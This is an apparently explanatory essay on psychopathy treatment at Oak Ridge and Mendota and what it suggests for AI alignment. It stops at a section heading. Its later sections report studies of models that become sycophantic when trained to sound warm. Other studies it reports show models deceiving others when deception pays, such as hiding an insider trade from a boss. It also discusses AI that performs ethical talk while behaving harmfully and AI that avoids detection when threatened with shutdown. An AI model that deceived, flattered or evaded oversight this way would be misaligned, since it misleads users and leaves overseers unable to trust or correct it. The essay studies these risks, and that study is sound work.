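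The comparison also depends on conditions at the ordinary institutions, one of which, Lincoln Hills, sent boys to Mendota. Urban Milwaukee's *See Inside New Juvenile Detention Facility* (2026) describes a history of abuse and unsafe conditions there and at the neighbouring girls' prison, and reports that the two only recently complied with reforms ordered by a federal court. If Lincoln Hills was already making boys more violent in the 1990s, Mendota could have looked effective just by keeping them away from it. But conditions may have been better then. Milwaukee's county board declared an emergency over conditions at the state's youth prisons only in about 2016, long after the boys in the 2006 study had left custody.

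The reason for the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy the treatment in a state with decent youth prisons, though it hardly matters to a judge deciding which of the two places to send a boy to.

### What changed during treatment

If decompression works as its designers think, boys should become less defiant at the centre, and those who change most should do best afterwards. *Evidence of Treatment Progress and Therapeutic Outcomes Among Adolescents With Psychopathic Features* (Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues, 2007) tested this in 86 boys admitted consecutively in 1999 and 2000. Boys with higher psychopathy scores behaved worse when they arrived. By the end, the scores no longer predicted behaviour, and only the length of treatment did. Boys' final behaviour ratings predicted whether they were violent over the next four years, but their original psychopathy scores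 didn't.

Psychopathy scores usually predict violence among young offenders. In *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, Allen, Gullapalli and colleagues (2024) followed 254 young men from a New Mexico youth prison for five years and found that those with higher scores were rearrested sooner for violent felonies. Treatment at Mendota may have eliminated this relationship, or the sample of 86 may have been too small for it to show, particularly if most of the boys had similar scores to begin with.

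The 2007 study had no untreated group. Institutions send boys to Mendota when they are at their worst, and people at their worst tend to improve somewhat even without treatment. The boys were also getting older, which may have helped. Boys who stayed longer improved more, so Caldwell and colleagues concluded that psychopathic boys need long and intensive treatment. But staff may have kept boys who were making progress and given up on the rest.

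The result is still awkward for the skill explanation, because the boys with the best final ratings were the least violent after release.

In 2011 Caldwell analyzed the checklist's traits separately. The boys with the highest interpersonal scores, which cover traits such as grandiosity and manipulation, behaved worst on arrival and then improved the most. Treatment was associated with less offending, both violent and general, whichever traits a boy had. Manipulative boys may be good at earning points, and boys who behave worst at first have more room to improve. But if treatment had made these boys better at preying on others, it should have been associated with more offending later.

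In *Treatment-Related Changes in Psychopathy Features and Behavior in Adolescent Offenders*, Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues (2012) also examined whether the boys' personalities changed. They gave 127 boys a questionnaire about their own traits on arrival and every 90 days afterwards. Among the 77 who filled it in at least three times, scores for callousness, narcissism and impulsivity all fell, and boys whose scores fell also behaved better.

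This is weak evidence of a change in character. The boys rated themselves in a place where good behaviour brought privileges and earlier release, and a boy who had learned what staff wanted to hear could easily have described himself as kinder. Again, there was no untreated group. The centre claims in its slides that treatment "breaks psychopathic features" and works best for the most psychopathic boys, which is more than these studies can support. The fall in violence charges is much better evidence, since a boy can't reduce those by changing his answers on a questionnaire.

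### The evaluators and the lack of a repeat

Most of the people who evaluated Mendota had helped build it. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center lists Caldwell as its research director and Van Rybroek as its director, and McCormick, who designed the points system, helped write the papers on progress during treatment. They believed in the program, and its budget depended partly on their results. This doesn't mean they did anything wrong. They used court records, which they didn't control, and the 2006 study had two outside authors, Jennifer Skeem and Randall Salekin. But evaluators make many small decisions about whom to include and how to adjust the figures, and those who hope a program works may tend to make them in its favor.

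An independent replication would help more than another analysis of the same boys. In January 2026, Chinchilla and colleagues wrote that, apart from studies of new groups of boys at Mendota, the approach did not appear to have been tested in an independent sample. That is disappointing after three decades. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising", which seems about right.

All the evidence also concerns adolescents, mostly boys in their mid to late teens. *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses* summarises the objections to applying the concept of psychopathy at this age. Self-centredness and risk-taking may be fairly normal in teenagers, who also change a great deal as they grow up. Michael Vitacco, who worked at Mendota's parent hospital, defends careful use of the concept, but he and a colleague still describe applying it to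 adolescents as "fraught with uncertainty" (Vitacco and Vincent).

The comparison boys were growing up too, so growing up can't explain why the treated boys did better. But the boys' age does make the result harder to apply to adults. Two years of decent treatment may still change how a 16-year-old with a score of 28 turns out, while a 35-year-old with the same score has had many more years to settle into his habits. The studies also don't follow the boys far into adulthood. Even the longest follow-up in the cost study lasted less than eight years.

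Wisconsin judged the evidence strong enough to expand the centre. The state's health department announced in *Groundbreaking Launches Construction Phase of Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center Expansion and Renovation* that a $65.9 million building project would give girls access to the programme for the first time. The 2019 plan was for two new units for 30 boys and two for 20 girls.

The ordinary institutions are changing as well. State law requires Lincoln Hills to stop holding young people by 2029. FOX6's *New Wisconsin youth correctional center to open in Milwaukee* describes a 32-bed centre that is due to open in November 2026 and will offer therapy closer to the boys' homes. Milwaukee County has built another 32-bed centre, where every child will receive dialectical behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that teaches people to manage strong emotions. If these centres are better than the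 old institutions, comparing Mendota with them will be a harder and more useful test.

### Mendota beside Oak Ridge

The table shows why the two programmes can't be treated as a pair of experiments in which teaching empathy made people worse and using rewards made them better.

| | Oak Ridge | Mendota |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly adults, many of them young, and a few teenagers | Boys of 12 to 17 |
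| Staffing | Three nurses for 150 patients, with patients running the therapy | A psychologist, a social worker and a half-time psychiatrist for every 20 boys |
| Coercion | Disorienting drugs, forced nudity, long confinement with other patients | Locked cells and restraints, but boys could refuse treatment |
| Incentives | Fourteen perfect days to leave the disciplinary programme; release for those who cooperated | Privileges the next day; earlier release for those who improved |
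| Target of change | Psychological defences, insight and concern for others | Defiance first, then aggression and social skills |
| Comparison group | Mostly men who had gone to prison | Boys in ordinary youth institutions |
| Violent reoffending among those high in psychopathy | 77%, against 55% of untreated men | Less than half the comparison group's rate |

Almost any difference in the table could account for the different results. Teenagers may be easier to change than men. Professional staff may have stopped the boys from bullying one another, which nobody did reliably at Oak Ridge. Mendota also avoided the long punishments that may have made psychopathic men at Oak Ridge angrier. Van Rybroek and Caldwell describe a boy trapped between defiance and sanctions, and their account would fit a man at Oak Ridge who kept falling short of fourteen perfect days just as well.

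Teaching empathy wasn't a clear difference between the two programmes. Patients at Oak Ridge spent much of their time confronting and policing one another, while Mendota included lessons about getting along with people. If teaching social skills to psychopathic people usually made them more violent, the boys at Mendota should have shown some sign of it, and they didn't. Mendota's results therefore count against the idea that such lessons are dangerous in every setting. They can't show that the lessons helped, because the boys also had Mendota's staff, received daily rewards and were out of an ordinary youth prison.

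Mendota could separate these effects without denying anyone treatment. It could give every boy the same staff, security and points, and choose at random which boys start the social-skills lessons immediately and which start six months later. Staff could then compare the two groups' behaviour on the ward before the second group began. With a few dozen boys at a time, a clear answer would probably take several years. It would cover only fights and threats inside the centre, because all the boys would have had the lessons by the time they left.

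## What lesson has been drawn for AI?

The claim that therapy turns psychopathic people into better manipulators had appeared in writing on AI by 2012. That year the writer Gwern compiled *Notes on Psychopathy* for the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. Its introduction presents the claim as a finding, but in an excerpt further down, Harris and Rice write only that they "speculated" about what the Oak Ridge patients had learned.

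Gwern was more interested in how likely an AI is to "just be nice to us" if even healthy people with a normal upbringing can be destructive and amoral. Several of the excerpts are relevant. Hare found little correlation between IQ and Factor 1 scores. A study of 1,090 pairs of teenage twins found that sharing a home explained almost none of the differences in psychopathic traits. Parenting that encourages empathy is associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional deficits of psychopathy.

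None of this depends on Oak Ridge. A single intelligent, callous person is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but that example is less help in judging how likely an AI is to be unkind. Only about 1% of people are psychopathic, so nearly everyone who grows up among other people comes to care about some of them. That rate may not apply to AI, because an AI doesn't inherit a human brain.

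### From skill to manipulation

The argument that leads from the therapy claim to AI has four steps:

1. Working out what people think and feel is a skill.
2. A skill serves whatever aims its owner already has.
3. Training that improves this skill without changing the aims therefore increases the owner's power to manipulate people.
4. Anyone who trains an AI must therefore change what it aims at, and not just how well it understands people.

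An AI's "aim" here means whatever result it tends to bring about after training. It doesn't have to want anything.

Suppose a lender uses a chatbot to sell a bad loan, and the chatbot's only aim is to make the lender money. Each sale earns the lender $10 and costs the customer $30. If one customer in five accepts, the average loss is $6 per customer approached. The developers then train the chatbot to notice when people are anxious or embarrassed, and three in five accept. The average loss rises to $18, although the chatbot's aim hasn't changed.

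Suppose the developers also make the chatbot give customers' losses half the weight of the lender's gains. A sale is then worth $10 − $15 = −$5, so the chatbot stops offering the loan, no matter how persuasive it could be.

Psychopathic offenders usually do well on tests of theory of mind, so the idea that understanding people is a skill separate from caring about them doesn't depend on Oak Ridge. The idea that this skill serves existing aims doesn't depend on Oak Ridge either, and it fits the experiments on children's selfish and polite lies. But "whatever aims" is too strong, since the study of Saudi teenagers suggests that understanding others may sometimes restrain people.

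If people get better at reading others and their aims stay the same, they become more able to manipulate almost by definition. We need evidence on whether real training leaves callous aims unchanged, and whether the added ability then leads to harm. Oak Ridge would be a striking example of both if the men became more violent because they had gained this skill. But it is at least as plausible that they became more violent because the programme humiliated them, and in that case we can learn nothing from Oak Ridge about an AI that learns to read people.

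The conclusion that developers must change an AI's aims also needs qualifying. More skill will make an AI more helpful if its aims are already good, and if they are bad, developers can restrict what it does instead of changing them. Wong sought to contain psychopathic prisoners' personality and treat their behaviour, and Mendota gave boys reasons to behave without first making them kind. The lender could similarly have an employee check every offer. But checking works less well as an AI gets better at persuading the checker, so getting the aims right would be safer for a very capable system.

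### Learning to say the right things

Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist who has treated perpetrators of sexual violence for over twenty years, draws a different lesson in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. Some of these offenders learn to name their distorted thinking, write thoughtful essays about their victims and improve their risk scores, but then behave as they did before. Fukui thinks something similar can happen with *alignment*, the attempt to make an AI behave as people intend. The AI may talk about ethics and concern for others while its behaviour remains harmful.

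On this account, rewarding the right words is enough to cause the problem, even if treatment doesn't teach anyone to manipulate. This seems more relevant to AI than the Oak Ridge claim, because developers judge a language model (an AI trained to predict text) largely by what it writes.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way AI training goes wrong. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second program to imitate their choices, and adjust the model until it scores well with that program. People sometimes prefer a convincing answer that confirms their beliefs to an accurate one, so the model learns to flatter them. A therapist makes much the same mistake by recommending release for whichever patient sounds most insightful.

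Fukui overstates the parallel with offender treatment by calling it "exact". Unlike a model, an offender has a sentence to shorten and a life outside the therapy group. Fukui's account of treatment is also a clinician's impression, like Cleckley's. The experiments on AI gave models written instructions and did not retrain them. Instructing a model is closer than retraining to what a therapist does, but the results can't show what training would do.

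### Would a vulnerable machine care about others?

Some researchers conclude that good aims require something like affective empathy. In their view, a machine will reliably care about harm to others only if it can be harmed itself. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, that people who lack empathy can learn to react to others' emotions in a purely intellectual way, but this hardly stops them from doing harm. An AI that only performs sympathy may be no safer. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

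In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man outlined how to build such a machine. It would have internal variables that represent its health and would act to keep them in balance, which bad actions would upset and good ones would restore. *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), which both men wrote with Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, presents artificial empathy as the way to keep robots from becoming antisocial.

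Looking after oneself isn't the same as caring about others. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which doesn't care about the cat just because it returns to its charger when its battery is low. Psychopathic people are a harder case for the proposal. They have bodies, feel pain and will die, yet some still hurt others without remorse, so vulnerability can't be enough. The designers would also have to tie the machine's health to other people's, and any concern it had for them would come mostly from that tie.

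In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) accept that self-preservation alone does not explain concern for others. To explain it, they start from *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's choices can affect its future. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and a broken robot that cannot move has none. A robot that tried to maximise its empowerment over a long period would therefore avoid breaking down.

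Other agents affect what the robot can reach. If 8 of the 16 rooms are behind a door that only a caretaker can open, the robot has more options while she is well and willing to help, so it has a reason to look after her. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such a robot would have no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself and protect that partner's options along with its own.

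But the robot could also take her key. It would then have all 16 rooms to itself and no further reason to look after her. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that restricting others is "frequently maladaptive", because agents that cooperate keep more futures open for everyone. That may well be true of agents that need one another. But according to the usual evolutionary account of psychopathy, a few cheats can do well among people who cooperate, and an AI far more capable than people might not need them much. The proposal is still a theory, although Christov-Moore and colleagues outline how to examine it in simulated agents.

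Making a machine vulnerable could even make it more dangerous. A psychopathic man does harm partly because he pursues his own interests without caring about anyone else's, and a machine with something to lose has its own interests too. Crable points out that threatening an AI with shutdown might only give it a reason to avoid detection. The same worry seems to apply to an AI trying to protect its health. *Artificial consciousness* also reports the objection that a conscious machine might suffer, and a proposal to suspend research on such machines until 2050 for that reason.

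Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that ethical understanding depends on feeling the consequences of one's actions through a biological nervous system, which nobody can manufacture. Stewart therefore doubts that any AI design could achieve it. On this view, an AI might act lovingly because it had calculated that this was useful, and stop if the calculation changed. Stewart uses psychopathic people to illustrate the danger of imitated empathy, but they also have biological nervous systems, so having one isn't enough for ethical understanding. It may still be necessary, but the comparison with psychopathy doesn't show that it is.

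### Byrnes on missing social instincts

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers how artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, might choose its actions. An AI that can found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding actions that work, and Byrnes thinks there are only two in practice. It can imitate people who know what to do, or it can search for actions that bring about a chosen result.

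An AI that searches for ways to get results will lie and steal whenever that works, unless its designers prevent it. Byrnes thinks the obvious ways of doing so fail. If the designers reward the AI for making someone happy, it may drug that person by force. If they penalise it for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Patients at Oak Ridge had a similar reason to look reformed.

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are sociopathic by default, because they mostly imitate people, and most people aren't ruthless. A commenter objected that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. The commenter also suggested that a model that began by imitating people might keep roughly human aims as it got better at pursuing results. Byrnes replied that the influence of imitation would fade as an AI made more discoveries of its own. Neither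 has direct evidence about superintelligence, since it doesn't exist yet.

Evolution made most people less ruthless by giving them social instincts, so Byrnes is trying to work out which instincts an AI would need. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he concentrates on two. "Sympathy Reward" makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes them feel good when they think people they admire think well of them, and over time leads them to take pride in being honest or helpful. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy basically to weakness in both.

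Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Similarly, if the lender's chatbot learned to measure customers' losses by how upset they seemed, it could improve its score by cheering them up after ruining them financially. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counteract this by making the AI take pride in respecting what people want.

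But people may be honest partly because they could get caught, and a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from being caught. Byrnes presents this as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash into admiring them. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time, and he doesn't claim that Approval Reward would solve alignment.

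His proposal has an advantage over the one based on vulnerability, because it tries to identify what psychopathic people lack, whereas they are already vulnerable. But his account of the brain is a sketch that he is still revising. The proposal is also meant for a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, so much of it may not apply to language models.

### Good conduct without feeling

Stewart quotes Lo and Ross, who call a language model "inherently sociopathic" compared with a typical person. Fabes and colleagues give a good reason to resist this description. A psychopathic person's emotional machinery responds weakly to other people's distress, while a language model has no such machinery, so how it responds to people is a separate question from what it feels.

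The difference matters because a lack of empathy doesn't make something dangerous by itself. A pocket calculator has no empathy, and it doesn't manipulate anyone. A psychopathic man who lacks concern for others still has appetites for money, sex and status. A language model has no appetites left over from evolution, only the tendencies that its training produced. Training can produce bad tendencies, though, and Byrnes would add that an AI searching for results might deceive people without any appetite for it. So the model's tendencies need examining, whether or not there is any feeling behind them.

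Even in people, good conduct often doesn't depend on feeling. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel very little for her last patient and still give him the right dose. Fabes and colleagues suggest that an AI can respond to distress more consistently than a person partly because it feels nothing and so doesn't get tired or defensive. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, a survey of what people want from robots, seven responses favoured a robot that understands people's feelings but has none of its own.

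Research on people also gives little reason to think that good behaviour depends mainly on feeling, since empathy is only weakly related to aggression. Wyrick (2025) argues in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* that an AI's ethics may remain a performance without affective empathy, but concedes that such empathy can lead to favouritism. It can also lead people to relieve their own distress instead of helping.

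The best reason to want more from an AI than good conduct in familiar situations is that nobody can foresee every situation. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist who works with Damasio's group, told Crable that an AI flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Crable gives the example of a program that schedules operations and starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more. A nurse who cared about patients might notice that this was wrong even if no rule forbade it. To avoid the mistake, the program would need an aim that covered patients' welfare in cases its developers hadn't thought of, but it wouldn't need to feel anything. Nobody has shown that artificial feelings would supply such an aim more reliably than other kinds of training.

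### Where the comparison is weakest

The comparison with human patients is weakest on the point that matters most to the argument, whether training can change aims. The Oak Ridge staff used drugs and locked rooms to try to influence men who already had aims of their own, whereas a developer can directly alter the numbers inside a model that determine how it behaves. Fabes and colleagues explain that training changes these numbers but ordinary conversation does not. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) compares retraining an AI to behavioural therapy and altering its reward signals to medication, but retraining and altering rewards are both far more direct than anything a therapist can do. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, later training removed most of a shift in manipulative and other dark traits, though the results for psychopathy were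 inconclusive. A developer can also copy a model, train only one of the copies and compare the two, which would have settled most of the dispute about Oak Ridge. But a developer who can change a model's aims may still not know what they are, because the developer has to infer them largely from how the model behaves in tests, and it may have learned only how to do well in tests.

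## What happens when language models are trained in empathy?

Training a language model to sound caring can make it less accurate and more willing to agree with people who are wrong. This harm differs from the one the Oak Ridge researchers suspected, because the models became more willing to please people, not to exploit them. Newer models can also work out what someone else knows and use it to deceive them, at least in tests that reward deception. This is weak evidence of what a model would do if nobody gave it a reason to deceive.

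### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, came closest to testing whether teaching a model empathy can backfire. They took 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style, with more reassurance, informal wording and expressions of empathy, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five language models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

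The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. These questions have definite answers, and a wrong answer could hurt somebody. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

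The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and said they thought he had. The original model replied that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model replied that there was no definitive proof of an escape, but that many people believed in it and declassified American documents supported the idea.

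In some versions of the questions, the researchers added a remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. In others, they added a false belief, such as "London is the capital of France". The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The figures come from several overlapping analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

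| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question, with sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question, with a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was especially wide when the user was sad or already mistaken. People find it hardest to correct someone in those situations, and a sad person asking about medicine may need the correction most.

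Ibrahim and colleagues summarise their result as an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. But the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, so the larger figures must come from particular models and conditions. The press release mentions 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which is a different quantity. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17%, the increase is 7 points, but the model makes 70% more mistakes. On average, the warm models made about 60% more mistakes.

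The warm models got more answers wrong even on plain trivia questions, where the user had expressed no view to agree with, so a readiness to agree can't explain the whole increase in errors. The training may also have made the models vaguer or less careful. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know exactly which features of a task cause the mistakes.

### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples are about, so the researchers ran several checks. In one, they rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining on these conversations doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

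The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed the problem. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

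The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals to make sure the facts hadn't changed. If GPT-4o often softened corrections while adding sympathy, the models could have learned to hedge from those examples, and warmth itself would explain less of the increase in errors. But simply instructing three of the models to be warmer, without retraining, also tended to produce more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection between warmth and error from human writing, in which people often avoid contradicting those they want to comfort.

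If so, better examples might fix it. The researchers propose training models on disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as skilled therapists' responses. They haven't tested this, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate.

### Pleasing people and exploiting them

The warm models learned only a style of writing, so the skill explanation for Oak Ridge doesn't fit them. Their training didn't reward them for working out what a user felt, and they gained nothing from a user believing that Hitler had escaped. They behaved more like a friend who can't bear to disappoint anyone. The experiment fits Fukui's worry better, since the models learned to sound caring without looking after users any better.

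Pleasing someone and deceiving them may still have something in common inside a model. Researchers can break a model's internal activity down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, in the same small Llama model that Ibrahim and colleagues used, 41 of the 100 features most closely associated with agreeing with a false belief were also among the 100 most closely associated with lying. The model had 65,536 features in all, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.15 (100 × 100 ÷ 65,536).

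This suggests that the model is doing something similar to lying when it agrees with a mistaken user. However, 24 of the 100 features for agreeing also appeared when the model judged whether a film review was positive, so part of the overlap probably comes from evaluating any statement. The result also comes from an ordinary model and may not explain what happened to the warm models.

Flattery can serve exploitation if somebody profits from it. A company that earns money for every hour a lonely person spends talking to its chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot agreeable. In that case the company has the aim of exploiting the customer, and the model doesn't need any particular insight into that person.

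### What an empathy score means for a model

To use people's feelings against them, a model would first have to recognise those feelings. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested eleven models from 2024 or earlier with tests that psychologists use on people. When asked which emotion a situation would produce, GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. It scored 83% at reading emotions from pictures of eyes, compared with 67% for students in Milan, although that difference could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 40%.

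Three of the models got full marks for explaining stories about misunderstandings, white lies, persuasion and double bluffs. Williams and Rosman count this as outperforming humans, but the human scores came from children, and the highest-scoring group was eight years old.

Psychology undergraduates averaged about 44 on a questionnaire that measures affective empathy by having people rate their own emotional reactions to others. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of the eleven models tested, and five models scored 0.

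The questionnaire can't show whether language models resemble psychopathic people, even though the models' good scores for understanding feelings and poor scores for sharing them fit the common description of psychopathy. A model's answer that it never feels upset on someone else's behalf may just repeat what its developers trained it to say about itself. They could raise its score by training it to claim feelings, but that might not change how it treats people.

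Williams and Rosman acknowledge that such questionnaires may not measure affective empathy well, even in people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) extends this doubt to psychological profiles of models in general. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pattern of stronger cognitive than affective empathy "tentative" and notes that nearly all the research uses text, which leaves out the voices and faces through which people express much of their emotion.

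Another way to avoid the problem is to define affective empathy by what the model does. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as giving a response that suits the other person's emotional state. This makes affective empathy measurable, and a model could have it without feeling anything. But the definition leaves out the sharing of feelings, which psychopathic people are supposed to lack, so a good score wouldn't show that a model had that ability.

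Tests of how models behave do at least show that recognising an emotion isn't enough to sustain empathy. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models best at identifying emotions often failed to stay empathetic throughout a conversation. A developer who wants a model to respond well to a grieving user therefore has to test its responses rather than rely on its ability to name grief.

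### Does understanding others lead to deception?

In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) call for developers to include theory of mind in safety testing because deliberate deception depends on it. They hope this would help show whether a model that gives a false answer is trying to mislead someone or just producing likely words.

Early tests were hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 did as well as people on standard stories about false beliefs, but that its training data probably included many of those stories. On forty newly written stories, it did about as well as six-year-olds.

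Small changes to a story could also lead the models to wrong answers. In one standard story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered many questions like this as if the person could see only the label. Later research suggested that models could often reason about beliefs well enough but failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this.

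Aoshima and Akiyama tested models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral on increasingly difficult stories, including some where a character hides an awkward truth to gain an advantage. The models did worse as the stories got harder. Training that made them better at general language tasks tended to make them worse at the hardest stories. Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that none of these models could scheme.

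That conclusion may not apply to newer models. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models could act on what they and others knew, instead of just describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task. Later models tracked what others knew as well as people did, and those that reasoned in writing before answering also readily deceived the other players when it helped them.

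Newer models are therefore better at both understanding others and deceiving them. But they are better at almost everything else too, so it isn't clear that understanding others leads them to deceive more. A developer could test this by adapting Ding and colleagues' experiment with three-year-olds. The developer would train one copy of a model on stories about what people believe and another on stories about physical events, then give both the same chances to deceive. Neither Ackerman nor Aoshima and Akiyama made this comparison.

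### Who supplied the reason to deceive?

Most tests of deception give the model a reason to deceive. In 2024, Hagendorff found that GPT-4 could mislead a burglar who asked where something valuable was. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that Hagendorff's prompts gave the model a goal and told it that only deception would achieve it. Misleading the burglar therefore shows that the model can pursue a goal it is given, but not that it would choose such a goal itself.

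Shkolnikov makes the same objection to a well-known experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager who received an insider tip, traded on it and hid the reason from his boss. Nobody told the model to lie, but the role and the pressure to make money both came from the prompt. Changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the illegal trade.

A false statement may not be a lie. Suppose a program tosses one coin to decide whether to trade illegally and another to decide whether to admit trading. It will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, although it isn't trying to mislead anybody. Shkolnikov proposes comparing false denials with false confessions. If a model denies 40 of 100 trades that it made and confesses to 40 of 100 that it didn't make, it is only unreliable. If it denies 40 but falsely confesses to only 2, it tends to make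 false statements when they benefit it.

Shkolnikov tested two families of models and found that some behaviour that looked deceptive did not depend on the model's understanding of what the listener knew. In other cases, changing what the listener knew changed how strongly the model preferred a misleading answer. So these models do sometimes use their understanding of what another person knows to deceive, though Shkolnikov argues that even this doesn't show that the deception originated with the model.

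The objection is fair, but it should reassure us only a little. A company that uses a model also gives it a role and a goal, and the lender's chatbot could cheat customers without any goal of its own. We would expect this from the argument about human therapy, that a skill serves whatever aim is already there. But these tests can't show that improving the skill would give a model a worse aim.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the research, argues that deception needs an incentive, a capability and something in the situation that triggers it. Theory of mind is one of the capabilities, so a model with more of it could deceive more effectively but might have no more reason to do so. The survey also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive will "inevitably" deceive when something triggers it. That is too strong, since examples of models that deceived can't show that every such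 model would.

### Persuading people with facts

The best evidence on whether understanding people makes models manipulative might come from conversations in which models changed people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of these, someone rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again.

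The models moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Some of the debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but this didn't clearly improve their results.

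The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information they provided. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well the model understood them fell by about 7.

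Understanding people may still have helped. The limit on length also left the model less room to respond to what people said, and the researchers had told the models to persuade with information, because earlier work had found this most effective. But most of the human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening, and they did no better than those who relied on facts. If the models persuaded mainly through insight into people, we might expect these methods to have worked better for humans too.

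Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. So a model can mislead people on a large scale without understanding them especially well.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser talked to people who could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21p, while the fundraisers raised it by 7p. People also rated the model as more empathetic than the fundraisers. Persuading people to give to a children's charity is hardly exploitation, but a dishonest organisation could use the same method.

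The effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The researchers told the models to persuade people, so these experiments also measure how well models can persuade rather than how inclined they are to do it.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

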